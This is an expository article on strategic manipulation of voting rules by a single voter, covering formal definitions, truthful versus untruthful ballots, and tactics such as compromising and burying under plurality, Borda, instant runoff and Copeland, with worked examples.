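# How a single voter can manipulate a resolute voting rule: the definition, truthful and untruthful ballots, and the manipulator's gain

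## What does it mean for one voter to manipulate a voting rule?

A voting rule turns voters' rankings of some options into a collective choice. A voter manipulates the rule when she submits a ranking that is not her real one and thereby gets a winner she prefers to the one her real ranking would have produced. This is commonly called tactical or strategic voting. Theorists use the word "manipulation" without implying criticism. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use it as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, and acknowledge that one may doubt whether the practice is manipulative in the ordinary sense.

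In their opening example, three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality. An alternative gets a point for each ballot that ranks it first, and the one with the most points wins. Ties go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet. Voter 1 will rank a first and voter 2 will rank b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she reports this ranking truthfully, each alternative gets one point and a, her least favourite, wins the tie. If she ranks b first instead, b wins with two points. No ballot she could cast would make c win, but this one gets her second choice elected instead of her last.

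Plurality counts only first places, so Conitzer and Walsh leave the rest of voters 1 and 2's rankings blank. Grossi (2021) fills them in in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, giving the three rankings abc, bac and cba.

### The vocabulary, and why ties matter

The n voters choose among m *alternatives*. Each voter has a *preference order*, her true ranking of all m alternatives, with no ties. Rankings list the best alternative first, so cba means c over b over a. Her *ballot* is the ranking she submits, also of all m alternatives and without ties, and it may differ from her preference order. A *profile*, P, is the list of all n ballots, and P(-i) is the same list without voter i's ballot. A *social choice function* f takes a profile and returns a winner or a set of tied winners. It is *resolute* if it returns exactly one winner for every profile.

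Plurality by itself is not resolute, since at the profile (abc, bac, cba) it returns all three alternatives. We can make it resolute by adding a *tie-breaking order*, a ranking of the alternatives that does not depend on the ballots. The winner is then the tied alternative ranked highest in that order. We used alphabetical order above.

Without a tie-breaking order, whether voter 3 gains depends on how she compares a set with a single alternative. Her truthful ballot yields the tied set {a, b, c}, and her other ballot yields b alone. Grossi describes two conventions for this comparison. An optimist judges a set by its best member, so an optimistic voter 3 would stay truthful because the tied set contains c. A pessimist judges a set by its worst member, so a pessimistic voter 3 would switch because the tied set contains a. Under a resolute rule, each ballot yields a single winner, so her preference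 order is enough to compare the two outcomes.

A resolute rule cannot always be fair to both voters and alternatives. Suppose two voters rank two alternatives, their ballots are (ab, ba), and a resolute rule picks a. If the voters swap ballots, a rule that treats voters alike must still pick a. If the names of the alternatives are swapped in the original ballots instead, a rule that treats alternatives alike must pick b. Both swaps lead to the same profile, (ba, ab), so no resolute rule can treat both voters and alternatives alike here. Alphabetical tie-breaking treats the voters equally but favours a.

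The tie-breaking order can also determine which voters can gain by misreporting. If the order in the three-voter example had b at the top, b would win the truthful vote and no voter could do better by misreporting. If c were at the top, voter 3 would get her favourite by voting truthfully, while voters 1 and 2, who both rank c last, could each gain by misreporting.

### The formal definition

Following Grossi, a resolute rule f is *manipulable* if there are two profiles P and P′ that differ only in the ballot of one voter i, such that

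f(P′) ≻ᵢ f(P),

where ≻ᵢ is the ranking on voter i's ballot in P, the first of the two profiles. In the example the pair of profiles looks like this.

| | Ballot in P | Ballot in P′ |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | abc | abc |
| Voter 2 | bac | bac |
| Voter 3 | cba | bca |
| Winner | a | b |

Voter 3 is the *manipulator*. Her *truthful ballot* is cba and her *untruthful ballot* is bca. The *truthful outcome* is a, the winner under her truthful ballot. Her *gain* is the step from a to b, one place up in the order cba. Neither of the other voters is a manipulator at this profile. Voter 1 already has her favourite. Voter 2 prefers b to a, but if she ranks a first, a still wins, and if she ranks c first, c wins, which is worse for her.

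The order of the profiles matters because voter 3's ballot in P is both the ballot she submits there and the ranking used to judge both winners. By that ranking, she gains by switching to bca. If the table is read from right to left, with bca as her real ranking, her change of ballot replaces b with a, which takes her from her first choice to her last.

The other ballots, P(-i), are the same on both sides of the comparison. The definition describes something a voter could do on purpose only if she knows those ballots or, as in Conitzer and Walsh's example, strongly suspects what they are. Assuming that she knows them is a strong assumption. The usual defence is that anyone who wants protection against manipulation should plan for the worst case, a fully informed manipulator, as Endriss (2019) advises in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*.

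The definition also assumes that nobody responds to the manipulator. In the version where c is first in the tie-breaking order, the truthful ballots abc, bac and cba elect c. Voter 1 can gain by submitting bac, which gives b two points and the win. Voter 2 can gain by submitting abc, which does the same for a. Both are therefore manipulators by the definition. But if they both switch, each alternative again has one first place and c wins the tie, so neither voter gains. The definition covers a change by one voter while the other ballots stay fixed, and it does not predict what happens when everyone votes strategically.

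A voting rule is manipulable if a voter can gain by misreporting at even one profile. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Suppose the rule is plurality with ties broken alphabetically. If two voters share a first choice, it wins, and the third voter cannot change that. So a voter can gain only when the three first choices all differ, which happens at 48 profiles. In each of these, *a* wins the tie, and someone can gain if the voter who wants *b* or the voter who wants *c* ranks *a* last. This is true at 36 of the 48. Plurality is therefore manipulable, even though no voter can gain by misreporting at the other 180 profiles.

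It therefore helps to use the word in a second, local sense. In *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, Salles defines what it means for a voter to manipulate a rule *at* a given profile. A rule is then manipulable if some voter manipulates it at one or more profiles.

### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium

A resolute rule that is not manipulable is *strategy-proof*. As Singh and de Raaij (2026) state in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, this means that for every profile P, every voter i, and every ballot she might submit in place of her own, the winner at P is at least as good for her, according to her ballot in P, as the winner after the replacement. A rule is manipulable if this condition fails for even one combination of profile, voter and replacement ballot.

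In game theory, a *dominant strategy* is an action that serves a player at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. A voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when voting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every voter. Under such a rule, a voter doesn't need to predict how others will vote, because knowing their ballots would never give her a reason to misreport her preferences.

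Plurality fails this test with three alternatives. In the example, voter 3 has no dominant strategy, honest or dishonest, because her best ballot depends on what the others submit. Against the original ballots, bca gives her a better result than the honest cba. But if voter 2 had ranked c first, cba would give c two points and elect voter 3's favourite, whereas bca would produce a three-way tie, which a wins. Plurality counts only first places, so her only other option is to rank a first, which elects a in both cases.

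Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, started from a more general result about *game forms*. A game form specifies the actions available to each player and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not the players' utilities for those outcomes. Gibbard proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. A voting rule is a game form in which each player's action is to submit a ranking.

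Manipulation at one profile can also be described in terms of Nash equilibrium. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. If the ballots in P are the voters' true preference orders, then some voter can manipulate f at P exactly when sincere voting at P is not a Nash equilibrium. Sincere voting at (abc, bac, cba) is not an equilibrium, because voter 3 gains by switching to bca. After she switches, the ballots form an equilibrium, although hers is untruthful. Voter 1 cannot change the result alone because b has two of the three points. Voter 2 already has her favourite, and voter 3 could only change the winner back to a, which she ranks below b.

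Taken over all profiles, the two translations are equivalent. Dominance requires honesty to be best against every possible set of ballots from the others, sincere or not, while the equilibrium condition assumes the others vote sincerely. But preferences are unrestricted, so any ballots the others might cast are also the ballots that some set of sincere voters would cast. If sincere voting is an equilibrium at every profile, it is therefore a dominant strategy.

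### One senator or a hundred

The definition concerns a single voter, and a vote in the Roman senate shows why that matters. In AD 105 the consul Afranius Dexter died violently, and nobody could tell whether his freedmen had murdered him or had killed him on his own orders. Pliny the Younger describes the senate's debate on their fate in a letter to Ariston, available in English in Roman Letters. Pliny proposed acquitting the freedmen, a second proposal was to banish them to an island, and a third was to put them to death. The supporters of banishment and of death were sitting together, and Pliny demanded that the senate count the three groups separately.

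Pliny gives no head count. Grossi uses illustrative figures, with a for acquittal, b for banishment and c for death:

| Senators | Preference order |
|---|---|
| 102 | abc |
| 101 | bac |
| 100 | cba |

In the staged procedure that Grossi describes as the senate's normal practice, the first vote would be on guilt, and acquittal would lose it by 102 to 201. The second would be between the two punishments, and banishment would win by 203 to 100. Pliny's separate count amounts to plurality, under which acquittal wins with 102 votes, about a third of the house. (This was a manoeuvre as well, but Pliny changed the rule, which is a different thing from changing a ballot.)

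The hundred senators who want the death penalty now face their worst outcome. If all of them rank banishment first, b gets 201 votes and wins. If only one of them does so, a and b tie at 102 votes, c has 99, and the alphabetical tie-break still selects a. If any two do so, b has 103 votes and wins. The other senators cannot improve their outcome alone either, because the 102 already have their favourite and the 101 already rank b first, so none of them can lift b past a. By the single-voter definition, there is therefore no manipulator at this profile. Sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium here, although two of the hundred could get a better outcome by switching together.

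One voter can still manipulate plurality among 303 senators, though not at this profile. If one senator moves from the first party to the third, each party has 101 votes and acquittal wins the tie. Any one senator who wants death can then vote for banishment instead and make it win by 102 votes to 101. If the tie-breaking order favoured banishment over acquittal, one such switch would have been enough at the original counts of 102, 101 and 100.

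A single voter is a coalition of one, so any rule that one voter can manipulate is also open to manipulation by coalitions. The senate example shows that, at a particular profile, a coalition may be able to manipulate the rule even when no single voter can. In Pliny's account, the senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him. Pliny guessed that he feared acquittal would win a separate count. Pliny never says which of the two remaining proposals won.

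### Where the concept comes from

People complained about insincere ballots long before there was a theory of manipulation. Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed a rule that gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot. According to Grossi, the French Academy of Sciences experimented with the rule, then dropped it because it was so easy to manipulate. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

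In a 1961 paper in *Econometrica*, the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson remarked in passing that it "seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which voting strategically can never benefit anyone. Salles, who quotes the passage, recalls being intrigued, as a doctoral student in the early 1970s, to find in it what later became one of the most famous results in the field.

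Gibbard was the first to prove them right, twelve years later in 1973, for all significant voting systems that leave nothing to chance. Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same result in a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin that year, and Northwestern University issued Satterthwaite (1973), *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure*, as a discussion paper. Satterthwaite wrote the version that people usually cite, published in 1975, after reading Gibbard's proof, according to Eichinger (2009), *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*. The result, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, concerns the single manipulator defined above. If at least three alternatives can win under a resolute rule, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter, at some profile, can gain by an untruthful ballot.

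## What makes a ballot truthful or untruthful?

A ballot is truthful if it matches the preference order of the voter who submits it, and untruthful if it differs from that order anywhere. Nobody can therefore tell whether a ballot is truthful by looking at the ballot alone. In the plurality example, voter 3's ballot bca was untruthful because her preference order is cba, but the same ballot would be truthful from a voter whose preference order is bca. An election officer who receives abc, bac and bca sees b win with two points but cannot tell whether anyone misreported. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, also notes that manipulation has a meaning only if we know the honest preferences as well.

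With m alternatives, there are m! (m × (m − 1) × … × 1) possible ballots. For a given voter, one is truthful and the other m! − 1 are untruthful. That leaves 5 untruthful ballots with three alternatives, 23 with four, and 3,628,799 with ten.

### Most untruthful ballots gain nothing

An untruthful ballot may leave the winner unchanged, change the winner to one the voter ranks lower, or change the winner to one she ranks higher. Only a ballot that does the last of these is a *profitable misreport*. The table sorts all fifteen untruthful ballots in the plurality example. In that example, a wins if everyone is truthful, and each voter considers changing only her own ballot.

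| Voter and preference order | Winner stays a | New winner is worse for her | New winner is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, abc | acb | bac, bca, cab, cba | none |
| Voter 2, bac | bca, abc, acb | cab, cba | none |
| Voter 3, cba | cab, abc, acb | none | bac, bca |

Seven of the fifteen untruthful ballots have no effect, six give the voter a worse outcome, and two are profitable. Some of the ineffective ballots, such as voter 3's cab, are untruthful only about second and third place, which plurality does not count. Voter 3 is a manipulator at this profile even if she votes honestly, because the definition requires only that a profitable misreport be available to her.

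### Actions that are not rankings

The definition of truthfulness applies only when ballots and preference orders are the same kind of thing. They are when voters submit rankings, as in what Gibbard called a *voting scheme*. In other game forms, a voter might put a cross beside a name or award stars, and the game form does not specify which action would honestly express her preferences.

To speak of manipulation in a game form g, we have to add that information. As Vlek explains, Gibbard did this with a function σₖ for each voter k, which assigns to every preference ordering the action that honestly represents it. Combining these functions with the game form gives a voting scheme v:

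v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

Suppose each voter in our plurality example writes one name on the ballot. Under the obvious σ, a voter's honest action is to name her favourite, so voter 3 votes honestly by naming c and manipulates by naming b. If σ instead made naming b the honest action for a voter with the order cba, voter 3 would be voting honestly when she named b. The voters' actions and the winner would be the same under either σ. Nobody would defend the second σ for plurality, but other systems can have more than one reasonable σ.

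Gibbard's theorem about game forms applies even to systems in which nobody has settled what an honest vote is, because it is about dominant strategies, and whether an action is dominant depends only on the outcomes it leads to. If a game form gives every player a dominant strategy for every preference ordering, the proof uses σ to pick out those strategies. The resulting v is a voting scheme, and Gibbard shows that with three or more possible outcomes it has a dictator, who is then a dictator in the game form too.

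### Approval voting

Approval voting is the standard example of such a system. Each voter approves as many alternatives as she likes, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. A voter with the order abc can approve any of eight sets. Four of them, {b}, {c}, {a, c} and {b, c}, include an alternative while leaving out one she likes better. The other four, the empty set, {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, don't misstate her order. Approving everything has the same effect as approving nothing, so the only sincere ballots that can affect the result are {a} and {a, b}.

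Which one serves her better depends on the other votes. Suppose there are five other voters and ties go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet.

| Approvals from the others | She approves {a} | She approves {a, b} | She abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 3, b 4, c 1 | a wins | b wins | b wins |
| a 1, b 3, c 4 | c wins | b wins | c wins |

She can manipulate in the second situation if we count {a} as her honest ballot, and in the first if we count {a, b}. Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, suggests that the honest ballot could vary with the situation. On this view, approving an alternative expresses a preference for it over the result if the voter abstained. When abstaining would elect b, she prefers only a to that result, so {a} is honest. When abstaining would elect c, she prefers both a and b to it, so {a, b} is honest. In both situations, this honest ballot is also the better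 one for her.

Wolitzky turns this idea into two conditions on voting rules, including rules that pick the winner by lottery. Let s be the votes already cast, and s + x the same votes with one more for x. Let u(x) be a voter's utility if x wins, and U(s) her expected utility when the votes are s. The conditions must hold for every s and every utility function.

- *Strong sincerity*: u(x) ≥ U(s) exactly when U(s + x) ≥ U(s). The voter is willing to add a vote for x if and only if she likes x at least as much as the outcome without that vote.
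- *Pairwise sincerity*: u(y) ≥ u(z) exactly when U(s + y) ≥ U(s + z). She is willing to vote for y rather than z if and only if she likes y at least as much as z.

Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, who had studied approval voting earlier, used "sincere" for the pairwise idea that a rule should never give a voter a reason to include a less-preferred alternative while leaving out a more-preferred one.

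Neither pairwise sincerity nor strong sincerity implies the other. Take a voter with utilities 6 for a, 5 for b and 0 for c. In Wolitzky's example of a rule that is pairwise but not strongly sincere, half of the winning probability is divided equally among the three alternatives and half in proportion to their votes. If the only vote so far is for a, her expected utility is 29/6, or about 4.83. Her utility from b is higher than that, but voting for b would lower her expected utility to 55/12, or about 4.58, because b would gain probability only from a. Making the probabilities proportional to the squares of the vote totals gives a rule that is strongly but not pairwise sincere. If a has one vote and b and c have three each, voting for b, her second choice, would bring her expected utility to about 3.31, while voting for a would bring it to only about 3.14.

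A rule that gives each alternative a winning probability equal to its share of the vote satisfies both conditions, but no deterministic rule does. Under ordinary approval voting, for example, if a leads b and c by ten votes, one more vote for c does not change the winner, so a voter who likes c least is willing to cast it.

Even so, a voter who knows the other ballots never needs to cast an insincere ballot under ordinary approval voting. Suppose x is the best winner she can bring about, and she approves x and everything she likes better. Approving x alone would elect it, since approving anything else only adds votes for x's rivals. If she also approves the alternatives she prefers to x, none of them can win, because x is the best she can achieve. So x still wins, and her ballot is sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense. She still needs to know how the others are voting to decide where to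 stop approving.

### Voters with ties or gaps in their preferences

Truthfulness also becomes unclear when a voter must rank alternatives she is indifferent between. Suppose she likes a best and is indifferent between b and c, but must submit a strict ranking. Both abc and acb report a preference between b and c that she does not have, and neither is more truthful than the other. Her choice between them can still affect whether a wins. Under Borda's rule with three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. If two other voters both submit bac, then abc gives b five points and a four, so b wins. If she submits acb instead, a and b have four points each and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. She prefers this result, but there is no truthful ballot to compare it with.

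If the ballot allows ties, she again has exactly one truthful ballot. With three alternatives, she can then cast thirteen different ballots, twelve of them untruthful. Gibbard's definition of a voting scheme allows such ties.

Other voters have no view about some pairs. Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, describe a traveller who prefers a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer and the city hotel to a mountain hotel in winter. She would never consider the seaside and the mountains in the same season, so she has no preference between them. If ballots can contain such gaps, a voter can misreport in three ways. She can *flip* a preference by reporting its opposite, *omit* one that she has, or *add* one that she does not have.

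A voter can gain by leaving out some of her preferences, even if everything she reports is true. Suppose each ballot gives an alternative one point for every other alternative that the voter reports liking less, and a voter prefers a to b, b to c and b to d. If she reports exactly these three comparisons, b gets two points and a gets one. If she leaves out the two comparisons that b wins, b gets no points and a still gets one, which could be enough to elect a.

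Kruger and Terzopoulou asked which positional scoring rules prevent each kind of lie. These rules add up points for an alternative's place in each voter's set of comparisons, and they may return several tied winners. Some prevent both adding and flipping, and others prevent omission alone. Only trivial rules prevent omission together with either of the other two.

A ballot can also be too short for a voter's full ranking. School-choice systems may ask students to rank a dozen schools out of more than 500. We can call a student truthful if she lists her real top twelve in order, but then two students with the same top twelve submit the same truthful ballot even if they disagree about all the other schools.

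### How large is the lie?

For complete rankings, we can measure how far an untruthful ballot is from the truth. The *swap distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they put in opposite orders. It equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other. In the plurality example, voter 3's truthful order is cba, and her two profitable misreports are bca, which is one swap away, and bac, which is two swaps away. With three alternatives, the largest possible distance is three, for a complete reversal.

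Obraztsova and Elkind (2012), in *Optimal Manipulation of Voting Rules*, give several reasons why a manipulator might want to keep her ballot close to her true preferences. If votes are public, or might leak, friends who know her views are less likely to notice a small change. She may find a small lie easier to reconcile with her conscience. She may also want to keep showing support for candidates she likes who cannot win. People do seem to limit how much they lie. Kumar, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Local-global equivalence in voting models*, cite an experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi that paid people according to a die roll only they could see. About 39 per cent reported honestly and 20 per cent told the most profitable lie, while the rest lied only partially.

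The usual method for finding a successful misreport puts the alternative the manipulator wants to elect at the top of her ballot, which can be a larger lie than she needs. Suppose her true preference order is abcde and three other voters submit decab, dbcea and cadbe. The Borda rule gives the alternatives on each ballot 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from top to bottom, and ties go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet.

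| Her ballot | Swaps from the truth | a | b | c | d | e | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcde | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 4 | d |
| abced | 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 5 | c |
| cabde | 2 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 4 | c |

She cannot get a or b elected, so c is the best she can do. Putting c first takes two swaps, but moving d down one place takes only one.

For scoring rules such as Borda's, Obraztsova and Elkind found an efficient algorithm for computing the smallest successful lie. It tries each possible position for the desired winner. For each one, it fills the other positions in the manipulator's true order, moving an alternative down only if the points from its current position would stop the desired winner from winning. The smallest successful lie can also be computed efficiently for Bucklin's rule, which counts first places, then first and second places, and so on until some alternative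 appears on more than half the ballots. The alternative with the highest count at that stage wins.

Finding the successful misreport closest to the truthful ballot is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, for two rules based on head-to-head majority contests. Copeland's rule counts how many of these contests an alternative wins, and maximin scores each alternative by its support in its worst contest. For both rules, the usual method quickly finds a successful misreport if there is one, but not necessarily the closest.

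### When checking single swaps is enough

A voter unwilling to tell a large lie might consider only ballots that swap two adjacent alternatives in her true ranking. With m alternatives there are m − 1 such ballots, so with ten alternatives she has 9 possible misreports instead of 3,628,799. Sato (2013), in *A sufficient condition for the equivalence of strategy-proofness and nonmanipulability by preferences*, showed that if voters may have any strict preference order, a rule under which no voter can ever gain by one adjacent swap is fully strategy-proof. Any manipulable rule can therefore sometimes be manipulated by such a swap, so voters' reluctance to tell large lies does not make it safe. Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, independently proved a version that also covers rules with a random element.

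Kumar and colleagues give a short argument that applies to deterministic rules. They hold the other ballots fixed and assume that no single swap ever benefits a voter, whatever her preference order. They then suppose, for contradiction, that a voter with the order P can gain by some larger lie. Let x be her favorite among the winners her ballot can elect, and let P′ be a ballot that elects x. If every ranking is allowed, adjacent swaps can turn P into P′ without swapping any pair twice.

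Consider the last swap that changes the winner, from some y to x. A voter whose true order was the ranking just before this swap would not gain from making it, so that ranking has y above x. A voter whose true order was the ranking just after it would not gain by swapping back, so that ranking has x above y. But P also has x above y, because x is the best winner available. The route must therefore swap x and y twice, which contradicts how we chose it.

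The theorem guarantees only that *some* voter at *some* profile can gain by a single swap, so a particular manipulator may need more than one. Suppose a plurality election has four alternatives, the two other voters rank a and b first, and our voter has the order dcba. With alphabetical tie-breaking a wins, which is her worst outcome. No single swap helps her, because b would still not be first on her ballot. Two swaps, from dcba to dbca to bdca, make b win. A voter with the order dbca facing the same two ballots would need only one swap, to bdca, to gain.

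The result also depends on the *domain*, the set of preference orders that voters might have and may report.

| | Rules covered | Domains where ruling out gains from adjacent swaps is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll | Deterministic and random | All strict rankings; all strict rankings that respect a given partial order; all single-peaked rankings; successive single-crossing rankings |
| Sato | Deterministic | Domains that meet a sufficient condition, including all strict rankings and all single-peaked rankings |
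| Kumar and colleagues | Deterministic | Exactly the domains with their "Property L" |

A ranking is single-peaked if alternatives become less attractive the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction along a line shared by all voters. A single-crossing domain is a list of rankings along which each pair of alternatives changes order at most once. It is successive if each ranking turns into the next by swapping two adjacent alternatives. Carroll notes that a similar result holds when voters may be indifferent between alternatives, if a local change is suitably defined.

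Property L requires a suitable route between any two rankings P and P′ in the domain. For each alternative a, there must be a sequence of permitted swaps from P to P′ along which a changes places at most once with each alternative that P ranks below it. Kumar and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using a domain of five rankings of seven alternatives:

cabzvwu, cbazvwu, cbazvuw, cbazuvw, cabzuvw.

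The rankings in the domain form a sequence, each one adjacent swap from the next. Suppose the rule elects a if a voter submits the first ranking and b if she submits any other. Whichever ranking is her true order, she never gains by submitting another in the domain that is one swap away. But if her true order is the last ranking, she prefers a to b, and she can get a by submitting the first. The only route between those two rankings within the domain swaps a and b and later swaps them back.

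Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, give a more extreme example. Four alternatives are arranged in a circle, and the only rankings allowed are the eight that come from starting at one alternative and reading round in either direction. No two of these rankings are one adjacent swap apart, so every rule passes the local test. But any fully strategy-proof rule that elects an alternative whenever everyone ranks it first must be a dictatorship. Panda and colleagues argue that the local test can still be the right one in such cases if voters really cannot report anything far from their true preferences.

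### Ballots that the rules forbid

These results about restricted domains assume that voters' true preferences belong to the domain. Election organisers can restrict the ballots but not the preferences. Conitzer and Walsh object to the proposal to invalidate every ballot that is not single-peaked, because this "just comes down to forcing voters to manipulate".

Suppose the alternatives lie on a line in the order a, b, c, and the organisers accept only single-peaked rankings. They accept abc, bac, bca and cba, and reject acb and cab because these put the middle alternative last. A voter whose preference order is acb has no truthful ballot, so she must submit one of the four untruthful ones or not vote. The formal definition of manipulation does not apply to her choice, because the rule assigns no winner to the profile containing her true ranking, which leaves no truthful outcome to compare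 with the result.

She still has a strategic choice. Suppose the rule elects the median of the voters' first choices along the line, and the other two voters submit bac and cba. The permitted ballot closest to her true order is abc, one swap away. If she submits it, the first choices are a, b and c, so b, her last choice, wins. If she submits cba, which is two swaps from her true order, the first choices are b, c and c, so c, her second choice, wins.

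## How can an untruthful ballot produce a better winner?

A misreport can help the voter only if it changes one of the totals that decide the winner, and different voting rules count different things. Plurality counts just the first places, so voter 3 in the three-voter example could only move one first place from c to b. The three rules below use more of each ballot.

The *Borda count* gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a ballot ranks below it. With m alternatives, first place is worth m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place 0. The alternative with the highest total wins. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda justified the equal steps by arguing that if a voter ranks b between a and c, nobody has reason to think she places b nearer to one than to the other. His count starts from 1 instead of 0, which raises every total by the same amount and never changes the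 winner.

*Instant runoff* (also called ranked-choice voting or the alternative vote) works in rounds. In each round, a ballot counts for the remaining alternative it ranks highest. The alternative with the fewest votes drops out, and the rounds continue until one alternative has more than half the votes.

*Copeland's rule* compares the alternatives two at a time. One alternative beats another if more ballots rank it above the other than below. In the version used in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016), an alternative's score is the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it, and the highest score wins.

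Ties still go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet, so when two alternatives tie for last place under instant runoff, the one later in the alphabet drops out.

### Raising a compromise

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same untruthful ballot produces a better winner for the manipulator under two quite different rules. The example has thirteen voters and four alternatives, and under the Borda count it runs as follows.

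| Ballots | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: abcd | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One voter: dabc | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Three voters: bcda | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Three voters: cdab | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Five voters: dcba | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total if voter 1 is truthful** | 8 | 17 | 26 | **27** |
| **Total if voter 1 submits cabd** | 7 | 16 | **28** | 27 |

If everyone is truthful, voter 1's last choice, d, wins by one point. Her truthful ballot already gives d no points, so she cannot lower d's score. But it gives c only one point, and she can give c three. If she submits cabd instead, c beats d by 28 points to 27. This ballot takes one point each from a and b, which she prefers to c, but neither could have won. The other twelve voters give b 15 points and a 5, so even a first place from her would leave either one far behind d.

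A smaller lie might be enough. If she only swaps b and c, submitting acbd, then c and d tie at 27 and c wins the tie. But the ballot cabd works however ties are broken.

Under instant runoff, the same election goes as follows.

| | a | b | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, round 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | a drops out; its ballot passes to b |
| Truthful, round 2 | – | 4 | 3 | 6 | c drops out; its ballots pass to d |
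| Truthful, round 3 | – | 4 | – | 9 | d wins |
| With cabd, round 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | a drops out |
| With cabd, round 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 6 | b drops out; its ballots pass to c |
| With cabd, round 3 | – | – | 7 | 6 | c wins |

Voter 1's honest ballot hurts her because of the order of elimination. Once a has dropped out, her ballot counts for b and keeps b ahead of c by a single vote. But b then loses to d in the last round, while c would have beaten d by 7 to 6. If she ranks c above b, c reaches the last round instead and wins. The smaller lie acbd also achieves this, whatever the tie-breaking order, because her vote passes to c as soon as a is out.

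Under plurality she cannot change the winner. The alternatives have 1, 3, 3 and 6 first places, and her vote can raise b or c only to 4. Her preferences and everyone else's ballots are the same under each rule, so whether she is a manipulator at this profile depends on the rule.

The *Borda count* page on Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, calls this tactic *compromising*, which means insincerely raising an alternative to keep a worse one from winning. Voter 3 compromised in the plurality example when she ranked b first. Large groups of voters can face the same choice. In 2009, instant runoff elected Kiss as mayor of Burlington, Vermont, although Wright had the most first places. Brandt and colleagues mention an analysis which argued that a third candidate, Montroll, would have beaten each of the others head to head. If that is right, Wright's supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss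 could have elected Montroll if enough of them had ranked him first.

### Lowering a rival

A voter can also leave her favourite where it is and rank a threatening rival lower, which is called *burying*. In the earlier Borda example, a voter indifferent between b and c faced two bac ballots, and b won if she submitted abc, while a won if she submitted acb. If a voter's true order is instead abc, submitting acb buries b and gets her favourite elected, even though the other two voters, a majority, rank b first.

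She can do this because the Borda gap between a and b on a ballot depends on how many candidates she ranks between them. Ranking c between them doubles the gap. Burying and compromising also work well together. According to Electowiki, a voter who thinks only two candidates can win has the most influence on that contest if she ranks her preferred one first and the other last, wherever they fall in her true ranking.

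Burying can be more drastic under Copeland's rule. Nurmi's *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences* presents an example by Alexander Mayer with three voters and five alternatives. The voters' true orders are acbde, bcaed and edcab. Voter 1 considers submitting adbec instead of acbde.

| | Truthful: beats | Truthful: loses to | Score | With adbec: beats | With adbec: loses to | Score |
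|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, e | c | +2 | b, d, e | c | **+2** |
| b | d, e | a, c | 0 | c, e | a, d | 0 |
| c | a, b, d, e | none | **+4** | a | b, d, e | −2 |
| d | none | a, b, c, e | −4 | b, c | a, e | 0 |
| e | d | a, b, c | −2 | c, d | a, b | 0 |

If everyone is truthful, c beats all four other alternatives head to head. This makes c a *Condorcet winner*, which Copeland's rule always elects. Voter 1's favourite, a, comes second.

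The other two voters disagree about eight of the ten pairs, so voter 1 decides those eight contests. They agree on the remaining two, ranking c above a and e above d, so she cannot make a beat c. But her untruthful ballot makes c lose to b, d and e, which lowers c's score from +4 to −2. The score of a stays at +2, so a wins.

The ballot also puts d above b to prevent a tie between a and b. If she only moved c to the bottom and submitted abdec, b would beat c, d and e and tie with a on +2. Ranking d above b removes b's win over d, so a wins outright. With alphabetical tie-breaking, she would need only a single swap, to abcde, which leaves a, b and c tied on +2, so a wins.

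After the misreport, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so there is no Condorcet winner. According to Nurmi, the most obvious way to manipulate rules like Copeland's is to turn a profile that has a Condorcet winner into one that has none.

In the thirteen-voter election, Borda and Copeland choose different winners from the same head-to-head votes. An alternative's Borda total is the sum of the votes it receives in all its contests. c gets 11 votes against a, 8 against b and 7 against d, for a total of 26. d gets 12 against a, 9 against b and 6 against c, for a total of 27, so Borda elects d. Copeland's rule ignores the margins and elects c from the truthful ballots, because c wins all three of its contests. Voter 1 therefore gets c by voting truthfully, whereas she had to lie to get it under Borda and instant runoff. She can't get a better winner by lying under Copeland, because she already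 ranks a and b above c and they still lose to it.

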